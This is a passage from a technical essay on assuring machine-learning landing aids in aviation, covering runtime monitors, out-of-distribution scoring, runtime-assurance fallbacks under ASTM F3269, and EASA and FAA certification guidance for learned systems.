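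For a camera-based landing aid, it is more realistic to prove something about the conventional software around the network. Suppose the network reports the four corners of the runway, and this software compares their shape with the runway's known length and width before it calculates a steering command. Engineers could try to prove that the software never commands a descent steeper than a set limit, whatever corners the network reports. They wouldn't need to define what counts as an image of a runway, because the proof wouldn't assume that the network's output is correct. However, the aircraft could still descend within that limit towards a road with the same proportions as the runway.

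## Detecting unfamiliar conditions and falling back

Engineers can assume that a machine-learning landing aid will sometimes mistake a road for a runway, or receive an input nobody planned for, and add equipment to catch the problem in time. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether the aid's inputs and outputs are safe to rely on. If they aren't, a fallback takes over, which may be a simpler system, a procedure or the pilot.

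### What a monitor can check

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* sorts monitors by what they examine:

| Monitor | What it checks | Reason to reject an image | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions monitor | Whether the listed operating conditions are within their limits | The aircraft is too far to one side of the approach path | Any condition that is not on the list |
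| Familiarity monitor | How unlike the training data the input is | The image is far brighter than nearly all the training images | An ordinary-looking image that the network gets wrong |
| Output monitor | Whether the network's answer or internal values look like those of a correct answer | No runway of the known size could have these four corners | A wrong answer that looks plausible |

A conditions monitor usually applies simple rules to measurements from other sensors, so engineers can verify it in much the same way as other avionics software. It misses a new condition if no rule covers the relevant parameter. Familiarity monitoring, which researchers usually call out-of-distribution detection, doesn't need a list of conditions to check. Snow might change an image enough to trigger the monitor even if nobody had thought of snow.

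### Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

The simplest method checks one property at a time. For example, engineers measure the brightness of every training image, fit a curve to the results, and reject any new image whose brightness falls in the most extreme 1%. They do the same for other properties. This method misses unusual combinations of ordinary values.

A common remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how properties vary together. If x is the list of properties measured in a new image, μ their averages over the training images and Σ their covariance matrix (a table of how much each property varies, alone and with the others), the score is:

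d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

With only two properties, this becomes simpler. If a and b are their distances from average in standard deviations, and r is the correlation between them:

d² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose bright training images usually also have high contrast, with a correlation of 0.8. An image that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in both scores 2.5. An image that is 1.5 above average in brightness but 1.5 below in contrast scores 22.5. If the training values follow bell curves, only 1% of training images score above 9.2, so the monitor would reject the second image even though neither value is unusual alone. The strong cyclones that Sun and colleagues left out of their training data were similarly unfamiliar, because the data commonly included low pressure, but not in the tropics.

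The score still depends on which properties engineers choose. They can instead apply the same formula to the network's internal values, which describe an image in more detail. But if the network has learned to ignore whatever distinguishes a road from a runway, those values will be similar for both. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from October 2025, identifies this as an open problem. Detectors do worst on inputs that look much like the training data but mean something different.

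### A test on runway images

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, published in April 2026, evaluates one monitor of each kind on a small network that draws a box around the runway. The network was trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested on 2,212 images of 79 others. Its answer counted as correct only if its box closely matched the true one and it reported no other runway.

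Their conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach path. Their familiarity monitor scored brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) one at a time. Their output monitor recorded the network's internal values for correct detections in training, enclosed them in boxes, and rejected detections whose values fell outside. The first two columns below give shares of all test images, and the last follows from them:

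| Monitors | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Familiarity | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Output | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Conditions and output | 7.4% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors rejected about half of the network's errors, but they did so by rejecting 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have removed 41% of the errors, so most of the gain came from using the network less. Of the individual monitors, the output monitor did best, catching about twice as many errors as rejecting the same number of images at random would have.

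These images were mostly ordinary, so the familiarity monitor had little to find. The researchers then altered the images in five ways, each at three strengths. The position data stayed the same, so the conditions monitor could not have detected the changes and they left it out. Some of the results were:

| Alteration | Network wrong | Images rejected by familiarity monitor | Errors caught by familiarity monitor | Errors caught by output monitor |
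| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 37% | 21% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 96% | 27% |
| Strong noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% | 16% |

In heavy fog, the familiarity monitor in effect switched the landing aid off, although the network was still right on 71% of the images. That is acceptable for an aid approved only for clear weather. Frosted blur is more worrying because it nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor rejected the same share of images as it had without blur. The blur apparently left the four measured properties within their usual ranges.

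The output monitor did badly on noisy images, probably because the noise affected the internal values it relied on as well as the network's answer. The researchers recommend filtering out unfamiliar images first and using the output monitor on the rest. They conclude that these monitors reject too many good images for a safety-critical system. A better network would make fewer errors, but its monitors would then have to detect rarer ones.

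### Checking the answer against the runway's shape

An output monitor can also use knowledge that doesn't come from training. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, adapted a check that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty signal among several. Their network estimates where the four runway corners are in the image and how uncertain each estimate is. Conventional software then works as follows:

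1. It finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four corners, given the runway's known dimensions.
2. It calculates where the corners would appear from that position.
3. It compares these with the network's corners and adds up the differences.

The software divides each difference rᵢ by the uncertainty σᵢ that the network reported for it, so a difference counts for less where the network was unsure:

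S = Σ (rᵢ / σᵢ)²

Four corners give eight coordinates, and determining the aircraft's position and attitude takes six, so two are left for the check. If the network's uncertainties are accurate, S should exceed 9.2 on about 1% of good images.

In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits such a short runway, so S was large. Valentin and colleagues then added the same error to the results for all their validation images, and the faulty cases were clearly separate from the good ones.

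The check fails when all the corners are wrong in a consistent way. If the network marked a parallel runway of the same size, a position slightly to one side would fit perfectly. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that this method cannot detect perfectly correlated errors. The network may also report too little uncertainty on unfamiliar images, which would make S larger and cause false alarms. Reporting too much uncertainty is more dangerous because it makes S smaller, so the check can miss errors.

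### When almost every alarm is false

Even a much better monitor than those in the April 2026 study would raise mostly false alarms, because truly unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose 1 approach in 100,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor catches 95% of these and wrongly rejects 1% of the others. In 10 million approaches:

| | Approaches | Alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | 100 | 95 |
| Familiar | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

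There are about 1,050 false alarms for each true one. A pilot who flies 200 approaches a year would get two false alarms a year and a true one about every 500 years. Nearly every pilot would retire without seeing a true alarm, and many would learn to distrust the monitor. Fighter pilots reacted similarly to the idea of an automatic system that pulls the aircraft up before it hits the ground. One told researchers that pilots would probably switch it off after a single unnecessary pull-up.

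The landing aid would also be unavailable on 1 approach in 100. At an airport with 500 such approaches a day, the monitor would reject five a day, probably in groups, because the same light rain makes every aircraft's images slightly unusual. The 1% also has to apply to the whole approach rather than to each image. If the monitor checked 300 images per approach and had an independent 1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, 95% of approaches would have at least one false alarm. Designers can require several rejections in a row, but this delays the response to a real problem.

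Reducing false alarms to one for each true alarm would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000. Testers could demonstrate that rate by running about 300,000 familiar approaches without a false alarm. The 95% detection rate is harder to demonstrate because testers have to choose the unfamiliar examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* notes that results depend heavily on this choice. It recommends specifying both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate in advance, instead of asking for a "robust" detector. It also warns against treating detection accuracy as a measure of safety, since a system may handle an unfamiliar input well and a familiar one badly.

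A thousand false alarms per true one may still be worth having if the fallback is safe enough. Let h be the probability of an accident if the aircraft continues in unfamiliar conditions, and r the probability of an accident if it falls back. Ignoring the small risk of continuing in familiar conditions, the monitor reduces the overall risk if:

0.95 × 10⁻⁵ × (h − r) > 0.01 × r

This requires h to be more than about 1,050 times r. If one unfamiliar approach in ten would end in an accident, the fallback has to cause fewer than about one accident in 10,500 uses. A go-around, in which the aircraft breaks off the landing and climbs away, is almost certainly safer than that. So the monitor could improve safety even though its alarms are nearly always wrong. But the system should switch to a routine fallback automatically rather than present each alarm to the crew as a warning to assess, because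 they would soon have good reason to ignore the alarms.

### Runtime assurance and the moment to switch

Runtime assurance applies this idea to control. A complex controller flies the aircraft until it nears a set boundary, and then a simple, verified controller takes over. Control engineers described this arrangement in 1998 as the Simplex architecture. The simple controller can have a narrower job, such as braking, hovering or limiting the speed, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). In an example of programmed automation from *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 runs a second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, that keeps the aircraft within the 747's limits.

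The main aviation standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known by its number, F3269. ASTM is an international standards organisation, and it wrote F3269 mainly for drones, though parts may apply to crewed aircraft. The standard covers any "complex function" that nobody has developed to normal aviation standards, including a learned one. Four other components surround it and do need that assurance:

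- an input manager, which checks that the incoming data are valid and consistent;
- a safety monitor;
- a switch;
- one or more recovery functions, which are the fallbacks.

The designer sets two limits. Crossing the inner limit, called the trigger threshold, starts the fallback. If the outer limit is also crossed, the whole arrangement has failed. The distance between the limits must be large enough to cover every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

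Suppose a learned controller flies an approach down to 200 feet, where the pilot takes over, and it must never go lower. It starts to descend at 30 feet per second, more than twice the normal rate. The fallback pulls up with an acceleration a of a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. If v is the rate of descent and t the total delay before the aircraft responds, the switch has to start at a height of:

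h = 200 + v·t + v² / 2a

The last term, the height lost during the pull-up itself, is 56 feet. With some invented delays, the results are:

| Fallback | Delay | Height at which to switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic go-around | 2 seconds | 316 ft |
| Pilot watching the approach closely | 5 seconds | 406 ft |
| Surprised pilot | 15 seconds | 706 ft |

On a normal approach, the aircraft descends through 706 feet about 2 nautical miles before touchdown. Below that height, a surprised pilot can't be the fallback for this failure. The threshold also has to change with the rate of descent. At a normal 12 feet per second, the automatic go-around could start as late as 233 feet.

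Fighter aircraft already use a fallback system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved an F-16 student pilot in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS does not use machine learning, and in this case it took over from a human pilot rather than an AI system.

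Its designers had to decide how late it could act. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not find the system a nuisance if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to recover. At the student's average rate of descent, an aircraft loses at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds.

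### Is it enough to certify the monitor and the fallback?

Runtime assurance is attractive because nobody has to prove the learned system correct. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but that the architecture keeps this from affecting safety. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls the approach the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced controllers. If this is right, authorities could approve learned systems by certifying only the conventional components around them.

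Those components would still have to meet the full standard. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain that the monitor and fallback need the same assurance level as the function they protect, so a level A function needs a level A monitor. The saving comes from their simplicity. Every operating point must also have both a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If D stands for a set of operating points, the arrangement covers only:

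D(covered) = D(monitor) ∩ D(fallback)

A monitor may have the same blind spots as the learned system. If a familiarity monitor is trained on the same images, its data has the same gaps, and if it uses the same camera, a dirty lens affects both systems. The best way to address this is with a monitor that checks for the danger itself rather than checking the input. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map, so it works whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or looking the wrong way. Likewise, a geofence, which keeps a drone inside a permitted area, uses only the drone's position, regardless of why it strayed.

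This reply works less well for a camera that finds the runway, because the monitor needs another way to locate the runway. Satellite navigation and an airport map could provide one, but if they were accurate enough to land with, the camera would be unnecessary. They can still serve as a rougher check that catches a 184-metre error but not a 5-metre one. The applicant then needs separate evidence that the camera's smaller errors are rare or harmless. Auto GCAS avoids a related problem because it was designed not to activate during landings, when a pilot flies towards the ground on purpose.

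An aeroplane also can't stop in mid-air, so it lacks the simple fallback of ground vehicles and some drones, which can come to rest somewhere safe. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that it can circle instead. Circling keeps it away from the ground, but only while the fuel lasts and the weather is harmless. American Eagle 4184, for example, was circling when ice built up on its wings. Defenders can reply that the fallback only has to take the aircraft to a state from which it can land some other way. For a landing aid, that means a go-around followed by an approach with a radio aid, or a flight to another airport. The applicant then has to show that one of these will be available, which makes the fallback much more complicated than a pull-up.

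The calculation of when to switch can also be wrong, because it relies on a model of the aircraft. A pull-up that is safe for a clean aircraft might stall one with ice on its wings. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace advance proof of the fallback controller. In the paper's simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. But the checks still depend on predicting how the aircraft will move.

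The fallback may also be a pilot who isn't expecting to take over, as on Air France 447. F3269 allows a person to be the recovery function, but its ground-collision example treats the pilot as the unassured function, because pilots are occasionally disoriented or incapacitated. Garmin's Autoland exists for the same reason. An applicant therefore should not rely on the pilot as the only fallback in the last few hundred feet.

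A better arrangement uses two fallbacks in sequence. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learned autopilot that falls back first to an automatic recovery function and then to the pilot. For the landing aid, an automatic go-around would take the aircraft away from the ground and give the pilot time to work out what happened. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a similar design for a neural network that flies as a wingman, in which a filter corrects unsafe commands and a safety pilot is ready to take over. But a safety pilot on a test flight is watching for trouble and would probably react faster than an airline pilot near the end of a long night flight.

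Even with a good monitor and fallback, the learned system's own reliability matters. For example, a learned system might misbehave dangerously once in 100 hours. If the monitor and fallback failed to prevent an accident once in every 10,000 times they were needed, accidents would still happen at 1,000 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure condition. F3269 therefore tells designers not to use runtime assurance as a substitute for good design.

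The claim is therefore too strong. Applicants also need evidence of how often the learned system will need the fallback, although they can gather it by testing. This also undercuts the promise that developers could update the learned system with little or no recertification. An update that makes the system misbehave ten times as often makes accidents ten times as likely, even if the monitor and fallback haven't changed.

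## What regulators now ask of learned systems

A monitor and a fallback can't make up for a learned system that misbehaves too often, so applicants also need evidence about the learned system itself. EASA set out the evidence it expects in Issue 2 of a concept paper, published in March 2024. For what EASA calls "learning assurance", the applicant has to show, with a level of confidence that matches the risk, that developers found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the system performs as required, generalises and is robust.

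The concept paper consists of numbered objectives, many with an "anticipated means of compliance", a method that EASA expects to accept. The paper is not law, but by May 2023 EASA was applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They break requirements into smaller ones down the left side, write the code at the bottom, and test on the way up the right side, first the code, then the equipment, then the whole system.

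For learned systems, EASA extends the V-shaped development process into a W. On the first descent, developers write requirements, collect data and prepare for training. They train the model at the bottom and test it on the way up. They may repeat this first half many times before starting the second. On the second descent, they convert the trained model to run on the aircraft's computer, and on the way up they test it again as they integrate it with the rest of the system.

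### Setting the limits of a runway aid

One of EASA's worked examples is Daedalean's Visual Landing System, which the FAA also examined in 2022. It uses a single camera to find hard-surface runways for light aircraft, by day and in weather good enough to fly by sight. It then displays how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path.

The applicant first describes who will use the aid, for what, and in which operational domain. The description must include scenarios in which the aid isn't working properly, such as losing track of the runway 300 feet above the ground. Because the aid only displays information, it is at level 1 on EASA's AI scale. The safety assessment then determines the assurance level. Suppose misleading guidance counts as a major failure condition, because a pilot who can see the runway would probably notice it. The aid then needs assurance level C.

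The applicant next defines the operational design domain (ODD), with parameters for the camera image as well as the flight. At this step EASA wants the applicant to identify edge cases and corner cases, exclude infeasible ones, and plan how to detect outliers and novelties. Specialists in the aircraft system and in machine learning review the ranges and how they depend on one another. An overlooked condition, such as snow on the runway, is easiest to catch during this review. Werner and colleagues point out that EASA sets objectives for the ODD but gives developers no further guidance on how to define it.

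That leaves the applicant a lot of freedom. Excluding approaches into a low sun, for example, makes every later step easier, because developers need no images of them and the model doesn't have to handle them. But the aid then has to recognise a low sun and switch itself off. An authority should therefore examine the conditions an applicant has excluded as closely as those it has included.

### Collecting the data

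The applicant divides the images into a training set, a validation set for comparing candidate models, and a test set kept for the final test. For safety-related uses, EASA requires that the test set share no data point with the other two. This is a weak safeguard for video, because two successive frames of one approach are different data points but almost the same picture. Testing on different airports, as Chigot and colleagues did, separates the data better.

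The data must also be complete and representative. The applicant can check completeness by counting the images for each combination of parameter intervals. To check representativeness, the applicant compares the distribution of the images with the one expected in service.

These two requirements conflict for edge cases. Suppose the ODD includes a low sun, which occurs on 1 approach in 500. A representative set of 50,000 images would contain about 100 with a low sun. If the developers distinguish 40 combinations of distance and approach angle, that leaves two or three images for each. They can collect more low-sun images, but then low sun is too common in the set, and the average error no longer estimates the error in service. The applicant can correct for this by weighting the results by how often each condition occurs, and should also report the low-sun results separately.

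Counting works only for parameters that somebody has listed. EASA acknowledges that nobody can list every possible background in an image, and that judging completeness usually takes extensive expert work. For images, it suggests an additional program that estimates how likely a data set is to come from the intended conditions. The program should give suitable data a high probability and unsuitable data a low one, but developers have to choose the unsuitable examples, so it has the same weakness as a familiarity monitor.

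Synthetic images can fill gaps, but EASA would ideally have a test set of real data, with synthetic data added where appropriate. The applicant also has to check the labels, because the model's answers are scored against them. A person labeling an image with glare may mark the runway's corners in the wrong place, and a correct answer would then count as an error. The applicant must also be able to trace every image back to its source and reproduce each change made to it. This makes the data traceable, but not the model's parameters.

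### Training and testing the model

Before training starts, the applicant records the type of model, the training method and the acceptable levels of performance, stability and robustness. EASA leaves these levels to the applicant because they depend on the use. The applicant also has to show that training is repeatable, for example by retraining with some images replaced or with different random starting parameters. Two of the resulting models could have the same average error but perform differently when the sun is low, so comparisons between them should include edge cases.

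EASA also asks for a generalisation bound. One kind limits the gap between the model's error rates on the training data and on new data, and it depends on the VC dimension d, which is roughly the number of examples that a model of that type could fit whatever answers they had. With n training images, the gap between the two error rates is, with probability 1 − δ, below:

√( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

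This limit is 23 percentage points for a modest d of 10,000, a million images and 95% confidence. Reducing it to one point would take about 1.2 billion images. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too loose for large models, and lets applicants calculate one from a large test set instead. Both kinds of limit apply only to the average error, so the error in a particular condition, such as a low sun, can be higher.

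The trained model then has to pass several kinds of test:

- its average performance on the test set;
- its stability when the input changes slightly, throughout the ODD and including edge and corner cases;
- its robustness in adverse conditions, for which EASA's examples include snow and fog;
- its response to inputs from outside the ODD;
- its response to "adversarial" inputs, which testers choose because they might upset the model even though no requirement mentions them.

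Thick fog is outside the operational design domain (ODD) of an aid approved only for clear weather. In fog, the aid should mark its output as invalid, so a test that measured only position error would not show whether it responded correctly.

If the model fails its test, developers will want to add images and train it again. EASA warns that retraining may invalidate the test set, because the developers have now learned from it, and that the applicant may need a new one. Images of ordinary approaches are easy to replace, but replacing the rare ones could take another winter of flying.

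The applicant also has to evaluate performance for every pair of ODD parameters. Ten parameters with five intervals each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. That is manageable, whereas all ten parameters together have 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations. But tests that cover every pair could still miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft is far to the left.

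### Freezing the model and watching it in service

Developers freeze the model's parameters after training because EASA will not accept a system that keeps learning in service. They then convert the model for the aircraft's computer, which may involve rounding its parameters to save memory. Rounding can reverse the model's answer in a close case even when its average performance barely changes, so the applicant has to test the converted model on edge and corner cases again. A final review, which EASA calls "verification of verification", checks that the tests were complete and that the ODD is still appropriate.

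The aid must monitor whether its inputs stay within the ODD, whether its outputs stay within their limits, and its confidence in those outputs. It must also provide recordings. Operators use these to check whether crews use the aid safely, and the applicant uses them to look for drift, such as a gradual change in runway markings. After an accident, investigators need enough data to reconstruct what the aid received and displayed.

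In-service recordings are valuable for edge cases because a fleet soon encounters more of them than the developers did. If 500 aircraft each make 200 approaches a year, about 200 of those 100,000 approaches will be into a low sun. However, engineers may never look at the recording of a failure that the monitor doesn't detect and the pilot doesn't report.

Adding an airport is a change to the approved system. According to EASA, the applicant has to reconsider the ODD, collect and label new data, and repeat much of the training and verification, but can keep the evidence for choices that haven't changed, such as the model's architecture. This could make an aid for small airports expensive, and those are the airports that most often lack radio landing aids.

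### How critical a learned system may be

In Issue 2, EASA said that it would not at first accept applications with learned items at assurance level A or B. Its reasons were that experience is still limited and that some of the harder objectives have no agreed means of compliance at the highest levels. This limit applies to supervised learning, in which the training data include the correct answers, as in the runway aid. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in data without such answers, and EASA would accept it only at level D.

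The imaginary runway aid is within the limit. If the applicant connected it to the autopilot for landings in fog, a wrong position could cause the aircraft to hit the ground. That would be a catastrophic failure condition, and a learned item at level A would be unacceptable. An applicant also may not lower the assurance level of items inside the learned component. Read strictly, this rule prevents an applicant from putting a simple check beside the network in the same component and then developing the network to level C for a level B function.

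The later texts keep some form of this limit. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports EASA as saying that its formal proposal of November 2025 initially limits criticality and rules out learning in service. A draft industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, also has limits, which its committee presented in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). For air traffic systems, these texts use software assurance levels (SWAL) from 1, the strictest, to 4.

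| Text | Highest level on aircraft | Highest level in air traffic systems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EASA's Issue 2, supervised learning | C | SWAL 3 |
| EASA's Issue 2, unsupervised learning | D | SWAL 4 |
| Draft ED-324/ARP6983, supervised learning only | C | SWAL 2 |

The committee's draft is more permissive for ground systems than EASA's Issue 2. A supplier could follow the draft for a SWAL 2 system and still be outside EASA's limit.

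EASA released a proposed Issue 3 in June 2026. According to the blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), it would let an applicant use an assurance level one step lower if the system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions, and an EASA board would decide each case.

There is a good argument for such a rule, because people also die when a useful aid is refused. But an overall benefit can hide harm in edge cases. If an aid prevented 20 accidents in clear weather and caused two when the sun was low, its net benefit would be large, and the lower assurance level would mean less scrutiny of what caused those two. Applicants who ask for the lower level should have to show the harm separately from the benefit.

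### European rules in preparation

EASA published its formal proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act of 2024. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, but mostly does not apply them directly to aircraft. Instead, its Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future aviation rules take these requirements into account. In the NPA, EASA proposes detailed specifications for this purpose, in a form it could later extend to other parts of aviation.

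The consultation lasted three months, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). The proposal covers AI that assists people (level 1 on EASA's scale) and AI that cooperates with them (level 2). By itself, it would not change the rules for a particular kind of equipment. EASA planned to do that with a second proposal in 2026, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. The affected rules range from pilot licensing to air traffic management and aerodromes, according to EASA's plan for the work. In September 2026, EASA's list of recent publications for Asia-Pacific authorities did not include the second proposal.

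The underlying law may change too. Nine days after EASA published the NPA, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending both the AI Act and the basic aviation law to simplify how the AI rules take effect.

The proposed Issue 3 extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, to symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit facts and rules) and to level 3 automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or be absent. EASA describes it as the last concept paper planned under its current roadmap. Reinforcement learning and level 3 automation make edge cases harder to handle. A reinforcement learning system usually practises in a simulator, so its experience is only as complete as the simulator's scenarios. The runway aid's level C depended on a pilot who could see the runway, but a level 3 system may have nobody on board to notice a mistake.

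The joint standard from SAE and EUROCAE is late. Their committee started work in 2019, and in August 2025 it was still working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. It aimed then to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Worked examples and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. The first edition leaves human factors and information security to separate reports, although the safety of a runway aid depends partly on how the pilot reacts.

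### The American approach

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles rather than detailed objectives like EASA's. The FAA intends to work within its existing rules, gain experience with lower-risk uses first, and rely on industry standards where it can. It distinguishes "learned" AI, whose parameters are frozen before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. In August 2025 it held a technical meeting on machine learning, where the SAE and EUROCAE committee presented its draft.

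The two authorities therefore agree on starting gradually and on treating frozen models separately from those that keep learning. They differ more in how they organise the work. EASA is writing a general framework, partly because of the AI Act, and classifies systems by how they share work with people. The FAA has no such law to implement and can decide more of the evidence requirements project by project.

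The FAA and EASA also use different language. The FAA's roadmap warns against personifying AI, while EASA writes about "human-AI teaming". In Issue 2, EASA acknowledges that AI systems do not have situation awareness, but still uses the phrase "shared situation awareness" for ease of reading. The FAA's caution seems wise, because a pilot who thinks of a runway aid as a teammate may expect it to warn of a problem that its designers never trained it to detect.

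Under EASA's approach, applicants know in advance that they will have to define an ODD and test its limits, which is an advantage for edge cases. Under the FAA's approach, specialists can adapt the evidence to the product, but the result depends more on what they think to ask. The joint standard could reduce the difference if both authorities accept it.

Europe and the United States differ more sharply in how they oversee air traffic systems. According to EASA, a European provider that changes its equipment or procedures gets approval for the whole change from a competent authority. The FAA assesses its own systems, and members of Congress were still asking for the test data on SMART after the agency had extended SMART nationwide.

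### What authorities have approved

In October 2024, EASA's AI programme manager said that the agency's framework would make it possible to certify a level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). In its September 2026 paper, EASA still described assistance to aircrew and controllers as something that organisations were exploring. It named no approved learned function and no assurance level for one. The paper was about policy, so it may have left out an approval that had been granted, but a first approval would have been an obvious thing to mention.

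EASA used Daedalean's system to check whether the guidelines were practical, and applied them only in part, so the system is not a counterexample. In November 2025, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* likewise listed visual landing among use cases for the guidance, not among approvals.

Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve more ambitious systems, those at level 2 or at level 3 with human supervision, before 2035.

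### Is this evidence enough?

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It also wants AI to meet the same standards as any other aviation system, and people to remain the only decision-makers.

EASA says that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations, so it agrees that learned systems should meet "the same standards" if that means the same safety targets. Requiring the same methods seems too strict. No trained network could pass, even one whose failure had only minor effects, because nobody can trace its parameters to requirements.

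The association has a stronger point about investigating failures, because EASA's recordings would show what a runway aid received and displayed but not why it chose the wrong strip of ground. EASA proposes explanation methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the network's answer. A map might show that the network relied on the grass beside the runway, but not what it would do when snow covers the grass. EASA acknowledges that learning assurance may not make a neural network transparent enough.

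Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reported warnings that adapting to EASA's framework could require significant investment, and that aviation businesses were considering whether the cost would slow development. Companies also can't plan for objectives that have no accepted means of compliance. Graphics processors, which many networks run on, still need separate guidance. EASA has noticed that some applicants are moving back towards AI based on explicit knowledge because of the high safety standards.

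This complaint is more convincing for less critical systems. A company that wants to use a network at level A has no way to show that the network is safe, and simpler paperwork would not provide one. For a level C or D aid, though, unclear requirements can delay a useful product without making it safer. Publishing worked examples with the joint standard, rather than six months later, would have helped.

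SAE International and EUROCAE stated in a presentation that "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This is reasonable only if the thresholds apply separately to each important condition, because an average over the whole test set can hide failures in one condition, such as low sun.

Researchers at NASA and elsewhere, working with the FAA, have proposed judging a system by its properties instead of by the steps its developers followed. In their scheme, known as the Overarching Properties, an applicant has to argue for three things:

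- **Intent:** the written description of what the system should do is correct and complete.
- **Correctness:** the system does what the description requires under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

This approach suits learned systems because it doesn't require tracing each requirement to a line of code. For the runway aid, the applicant could support correctness with tests, a proof about the software that checks the runway's shape, and evidence from service. Innocuity would cover whatever else the network had learned from its training images, such as a tendency to mark straight roads as runways.

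Letting applicants choose their own argument is also risky, because an authority needs more skill to judge a new argument than to check that they have completed a list of activities. A weak argument for innocuity could look much like a good one, since nobody can list everything a network has learned. Correctness is also required only under foreseeable conditions, so an applicant who never thought of snow could make a sound argument for an aid that fails in it.
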